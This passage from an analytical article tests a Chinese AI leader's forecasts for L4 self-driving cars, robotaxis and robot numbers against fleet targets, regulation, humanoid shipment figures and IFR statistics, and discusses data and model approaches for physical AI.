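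Waymo's plans are far smaller than this. Stumpf, citing the news site Semafor, says the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. Hitting both targets would mean adding 12,000 cars in 2027, or 0.015% of world sales. Robotaxis alone are therefore very unlikely to reach 10% by 2030, and most of the 8 million would have to be cars that people buy for themselves.

That could happen faster than the growth rates suggest. Carmakers already sell millions of cars with cameras, powerful chips and driver-assistance software, and an update could in principle turn a whole model line into L4 cars at once. Yu says that a car computer of the size QCraft planned to put into production in 2026 can deliver an "L4-level experience". Zhang's phrase, "have L4 ability" (具备L4能力), may even cover cars that can drive themselves but aren't legally allowed to. On that loose reading, he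 could claim success long before anyone used the ability on the road.

Regulatory obstacles are taking longer to clear. China's industry ministry approved its first two L3 models only in December 2025, the month of Zhang's declaration, and only for specified roads in Beijing and Chongqing. Robotaxi operators need permission area by area. Pony AI needed a new licence, which it obtained in April 2026, to join its two zones in Guangzhou into one of more than 1,000 square kilometres. In Shanghai, its newly licensed cars still run as a "demonstration".

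The United States has no equivalent national approval. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, so a company may sell an L4 car that keeps its steering wheel and pedals if it meets the ordinary safety standards. Designs that depart from those standards need an exemption, which federal law at the start of 2026 capped at 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer a year. States decide who may operate driverless cars on their roads, and California requires one permit to run them and another to charge passengers.

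Zhang told Ge in June 2026 that attention would now move to large-scale operation, policy and regulation, which fairly describes what robotaxis need. Private cars face another obstacle, because a company that sells an L4 car can no longer count on the driver to catch the car's mistakes. A robotaxi operator can limit that risk by keeping its fleet in a few cities and pulling every car off the road when the traffic lights fail. A carmaker that had sold a million L4 cars to private owners would have much less control over where people took them.

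## His robot predictions and the state of robotics

Zhang calls a driverless car a "robot that drives" (开车机器人), and he expects most other robots to take longer. By mid-2026 he had predicted that robots would outnumber people in about ten years and that physical AI would have its ChatGPT moment in about five. He thought general household robots might be more than ten years away, but that robots for particular jobs would come soon.

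Zhang's predicted dates for embodied AI's ChatGPT moment and for household robots are reasonably consistent. In October 2026 he said embodied AI would be widely used in specific settings within four to five years, which is probably what he means by a ChatGPT moment around 2031. A robot that picks orders in a warehouse could impress the public years before one can cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.

His forecast for the number of robots is harder to reconcile with this timeline. If general household robots come after 2036, nearly all of the nine billion or so robots he expects by about 2035 would have to be simpler machines, such as factory arms, delivery carts and vacuum cleaners. But he told 陈 at Boao that there would be so many robots because everyone would need one and could afford one. That sounds like a personal robot with many uses, the kind he expects last.

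### Why robots learn more slowly than chatbots

Zhang gave 海若镜 three reasons why physical AI is slower. People spent more than twenty years filling the internet with text, pictures and video, but nobody has recorded physical work on that scale. Physical settings also differ, so what a robot learns in a warehouse may be little help in a kitchen. Finally, mechanical parts don't follow Moore's law, by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, so more computing power alone won't give a robot better control of its hands.

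Household robots must also talk to people, work out what those people want and do it. Zhang thinks the theory and algorithms for this are still missing.

He named three sources of data that could make up for the shortage. One is first-person video of people at work, for example from a camera on a worker's head. This is cheap because the people are doing the work anyway. But video doesn't show how hard a hand is pressing, and a robot's gripper can't copy everything that five fingers do.

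Galbot (银河通用), a Beijing robot company, already sells a version of this. 王 (2026) reports in *银河通用王鹤：中国人形机器人出货量占全球80%以上* that customers film people doing the job on their own premises. Galbot then uses the unlabelled video to adapt its model to that site, without anyone having to steer the robot through the task by remote control.

Robots can also gather their own data. These recordings match the robot's body exactly but are slow to collect. Companies also face a circular problem, because they need data to make robots useful and useful robots to collect it. Wang Zhongyuan (王仲远), president of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, told the China Securities Journal that once enough robots are in use, they could become an "internet of the physical world" and lead to much better models.

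Collecting varied data may be harder than collecting enough hours of it. Companies shipped over 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). If each recorded eight hours a day, they would collect about 110 million hours a year. But many of them perform for audiences, and a thousand hours of the same dance teaches a robot very little about folding laundry.

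Zhang's other source of data is simulation, where a robot can drop a cup a million times without any real damage. Galbot used simulation to teach its robot whole-body movement. It trained the robot's control model in a simulator with reinforcement learning, using 100,000 hours of human motion from motion-capture studios and internet videos. The robot can now watch a person dance and copy the steps.

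Dancing is well suited to simulation because engineers know the robot's weight and joints precisely and the floor is usually flat. To simulate housework, they would also have to accurately model the friction of a wet plate and the stretch of a plastic bag. Wang Zhongyuan says simulators will never be completely accurate, because people's knowledge of physics and the rules they write into the software are incomplete.

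### AIR's loop, and where it breaks

Zhang's institute is trying to deal with this using a method it calls RSR (Real-to-Sim-to-Real). AIR professor Zhou Guyue (周谷越) leads the work and has spent years on it. In this kind of loop, engineers measure a real place and build a simulated copy. The robot practises in the copy and then tries the task in the real place, and engineers use its failures there to correct the simulation before the next round.

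Zhang calls the loop very hard to close, because a robot that succeeds in the simulator may still fail in the real world. Wang Xingxing of Unitree described how this happens in the August 2026 speech that 高 reported. A robot senses, moves and senses again, and each round adds a small error. The camera shows the hand about to grasp the object, but it misses over the last few millimetres. A five-millimetre error hardly matters when a robot walks across a room, but it is enough to stop the robot plugging in a cable.

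The loop can also go wrong at the start. A scan records an object's shape but not its weight or slipperiness, which someone has to measure or guess. Even an accurate copy of a kitchen represents only that kitchen. Zhang expects a breakthrough from RSR soon, but only in specific settings, which is consistent with his late date for household robots.

### Combining VLA models and world models

Even with better data, researchers would still have to choose what kind of model to train. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Zhang likes that it builds on language models, whose methods researchers already understand well, but he objects that words describe movement badly. For example, it's hard to say exactly how to turn a key in a stiff lock. He mentions an alternative that goes directly from vision to action and uses language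 only as support.

A world model would instead let a robot predict how its actions will affect its surroundings. Zhang told 海若镜 that the two approaches would probably be combined eventually. For example, a VLA could generate several possible movements and a world model could predict the result of each, so the robot could choose the best one before acting.

At the Beijing academy's June 2026 conference, a robot using a world model pulled a bag off a hook, opened it and fitted it into a bin. 陈's *世界模型,人工智能的下一个前沿?* (2026) quotes a technician there who said that a VLA can do this too, but needs several attempts to grab the bag in difficult cases. The world model predicts which ways of grasping will work before the robot tries one. The demonstrators were promoting world models, and the technician gave no success rates.

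Galbot already calls one of its systems a "world action model", so companies are moving in the direction Zhang expected, though how far they have to go is less clear. Wang Zhongyuan says the main existing types of world model are all a long way from a general model of the physical world. He warns against treating video generators as such a model, since they will show a pig flying. He expects world models to keep developing for at least another three to five years, and says research could stall for that long or suddenly take off.

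### What robots could do in late 2026

Robots are reliable when their task and surroundings stay the same. Wang Xingxing said that with enough data from a fixed scene, a model can succeed almost 100% of the time. If someone changes the object or the surroundings slightly, the success rate falls sharply, and each new task needs new training. Since Wang sells robots, this admission is more persuasive than a boast would be, but he didn't give a measurement of how far the success rate falls.

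Few independent measurements exist of how robots perform on tasks they were not trained for. Wang Zhongyuan counts poor evaluation among the main obstacles to world models and wants the industry to agree on shared tests. In September an open comparison of OpenAI's GPT-6 with specialised robot models appeared on GitHub, but it was not independent. The finance chief of Galbot, a robot maker, said at 甲子光年's roundtable that a small team inside the company had produced it.

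Galbot's best-known deployment is in pharmacies. Since December 2024, its robots have picked over a million boxes of medicine in nearly 100 shops in Chinese cities including Beijing and Shanghai, or about 10,000 boxes per shop. If the average shop had its robot for ten months, the robot picked roughly 33 boxes a day, which isn't much work. Galbot also says the robots run for a year and a half without a mechanical fault, but that doesn't show how often they pick the wrong box.

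Factories are a harder test, because a slow or unreliable robot holds up the line. Galbot's founder and technology chief, Wang He (王鹤), says the company's robots passed acceptance at the battery maker CATL (宁德时代) in March 2026 and now work there around the clock. In car plants, they take parts off shelves and load them onto carts. Wang thinks it could take another five years before robots can do jobs such as climbing into a car to tighten screws.

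杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%*, reports that over 60% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, education and data collection. Manufacturing received 13% and logistics 5%, about 4,000 robots in total. In the third quarter, growth came mainly from shops, theme parks and other public places.

Even the totals are uncertain. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 humanoids worldwide and Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reports that the research firm IDC put China's shipments at over 19,000, or 77.9% of the world total. Those figures imply about 24,000 worldwide.

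The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, is more cautious than the humanoid makers. In a September 2026 release, carried in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), the IFR describes most uses of humanoids as specialised, says they often need a person to operate them remotely, and sees no strong business case for them yet, particularly in industry. The IFR isn't neutral either, since many of its members sell conventional robots that compete with humanoids, but its account is consistent with where humanoids have been deployed.

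### Earlier dates from robot makers

Wang Xingxing expects embodied AI's breakthrough in two to three years at the fastest and five to ten at the slowest, or between 2028 and 2036. He defines the breakthrough as a robot completing about 80% of everyday tasks from spoken or written instructions in an unfamiliar place, such as a home.

Wang's bar is demanding, since a robot that succeeds at each step of a ten-step chore 98% of the time finishes the chore only about 82% of the time. A robot that met it would be close to the general household robot that Zhang expects after 2036. The ChatGPT moment that Zhang expects around 2031 probably requires much less, so the two men may disagree more than their overlapping dates suggest. By Wang's standard, Zhang's forecast would be near the slow end of Wang's range or beyond it.

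Wang He expects the ChatGPT moment in 2028. He compares today's robot models to GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, and thinks that in two years they will be somewhere between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They could then do many jobs without specific training, and orders would grow from thousands of robots to hundreds of thousands or even millions.

His comparison implies a later date than he gives. OpenAI took three years and nine months to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. If robot models were at the GPT-2 stage in August 2026 and developed at the same pace, their ChatGPT moment would come in about May 2030, closer to Zhang's date than to 2028. Progress could be faster this time because robot makers can borrow from language models, but they have much less data.

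Both Wangs run companies that benefit when customers and investors expect robots to be useful soon. Wang Zhongyuan's academy doesn't depend on selling robots, though it builds models for them. He gave no year for household robots, but said widespread use is a long way off because of safety, battery life and the complexity of the tasks. Ge reports that Zhang holds a similar view because homes are complex. Even Wang He says robots can't enter ordinary homes until they are extremely safe, because most people wouldn't know how to stop one in an emergency.

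### More robots than people

Zhang's boldest prediction is about the number of robots in ten years. According to the World Internet Conference summary, he counts industrial, social and household robots. At Boao he described them as intelligent robots, including advanced humanoids. He also imagined ten robots per person decades from now, but some of those would be virtual, such as chat companions and secretaries. Virtual robots shouldn't count towards the ten-year prediction, since software can be copied at almost no cost.

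Factories had 5 million industrial robots at the end of 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. In 2025, companies sold almost 250,000 professional service robots, such as delivery and cleaning machines, and 34.2 million consumer robots, mostly simple household ones. If consumer robots last about five years, perhaps 120 million are in use.

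Counterpoint forecasts that over 50,000 humanoid robots will ship in 2026, up 210%, according to 钛媒体's *机构：2026年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近300%* (2026). Including shipments from earlier years, about 70,000 may exist by the end of 2026. The table shows how fast each group would have to grow to reach 8.9 billion, roughly the expected world population, by the end of 2035.

| Robots counted | Starting number | Doublings needed | Required doubling time | Recent doubling time |
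|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial only | 5 million, end of 2025 | 10.8 | 11 months | About 8 years |
| Industrial, professional and consumer | About 125 million, end of 2025 (estimate) | 6.2 | 20 months | 26 months, from 2025 consumer sales |
| Humanoids only | About 70,000, end of 2026 (estimate) | 17 | 6 months | 7 months, from 2026 shipments |

Industrial robots clearly won't fulfil his prediction. South Korea has 1,066 of them per 10,000 manufacturing workers, against a world average of 152, according to IFR's *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026). If every country matched South Korea, the world would have about 35 million. IFR expects yearly installations to rise only from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029.

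The other two rows look closer than they are, because they are based on repeating one very good year until 2035. Consumer sales grew 37% in 2025 but only 11% in 2024. Ten more years at 37% would put about 2.3 billion consumer robots in use, roughly one for every four people. Humanoid shipments would have to keep tripling every year to reach even 2 billion by 2035.

The starting numbers are rough, since IFR's service-robot figures cover only the 238 suppliers in its sample. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. If there were 250 million robots at the end of 2025, the required doubling time would lengthen only from 20 months to 23.

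Zhang argues that robots will spread like phones and cost about as much. Mobile subscriptions grew from roughly 11 million in 1990 to about 5 billion in 2010, doubling every two and a quarter years. The number of robots would have to grow faster than that, even on the broadest count of existing robots. If each robot lasted five years, keeping 8.9 billion in use would also take about 1.8 billion new ones a year, well above the roughly 1.2 billion smartphones sold each year.

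The price comparison also conflicts with his account of why robots are slow to improve. At Boao he cited laptops, which became affordable as the technology matured, but laptops and phones got cheaper largely because chips did, and Zhang says a robot's mechanical parts don't improve the way chips do. The small humanoid that Unitree launched in 2025 for 39,900 yuan was several times the price of an expensive phone and couldn't do housework.

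His argument about software is better. He expects 80% of every robot's "brain" to be the same, with mainly the limbs differing. Developers could then spread the cost of one brain over billions of machines, and a skill that one robot learned might help the others. Galbot's finance chief, however, distinguishes between a slow system that reasons and a fast one that controls movement. Robots with different bodies could easily share the slow system, but the fast one, where robots are weakest, has to suit particular hands and joints.

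Zhang's forecast could still prove right if it counted every robot vacuum cleaner and talking toy, but 2035 or 2036 looks far too early for the intelligent robots he described at Boao. Yu Qian of QCraft imagines one or two robots in every home, cooking and minding the children, but says that is a long way off. With roughly 2.5 billion households in the world, that would still mean only 2.5 to 5 billion robots, far fewer than one per person.
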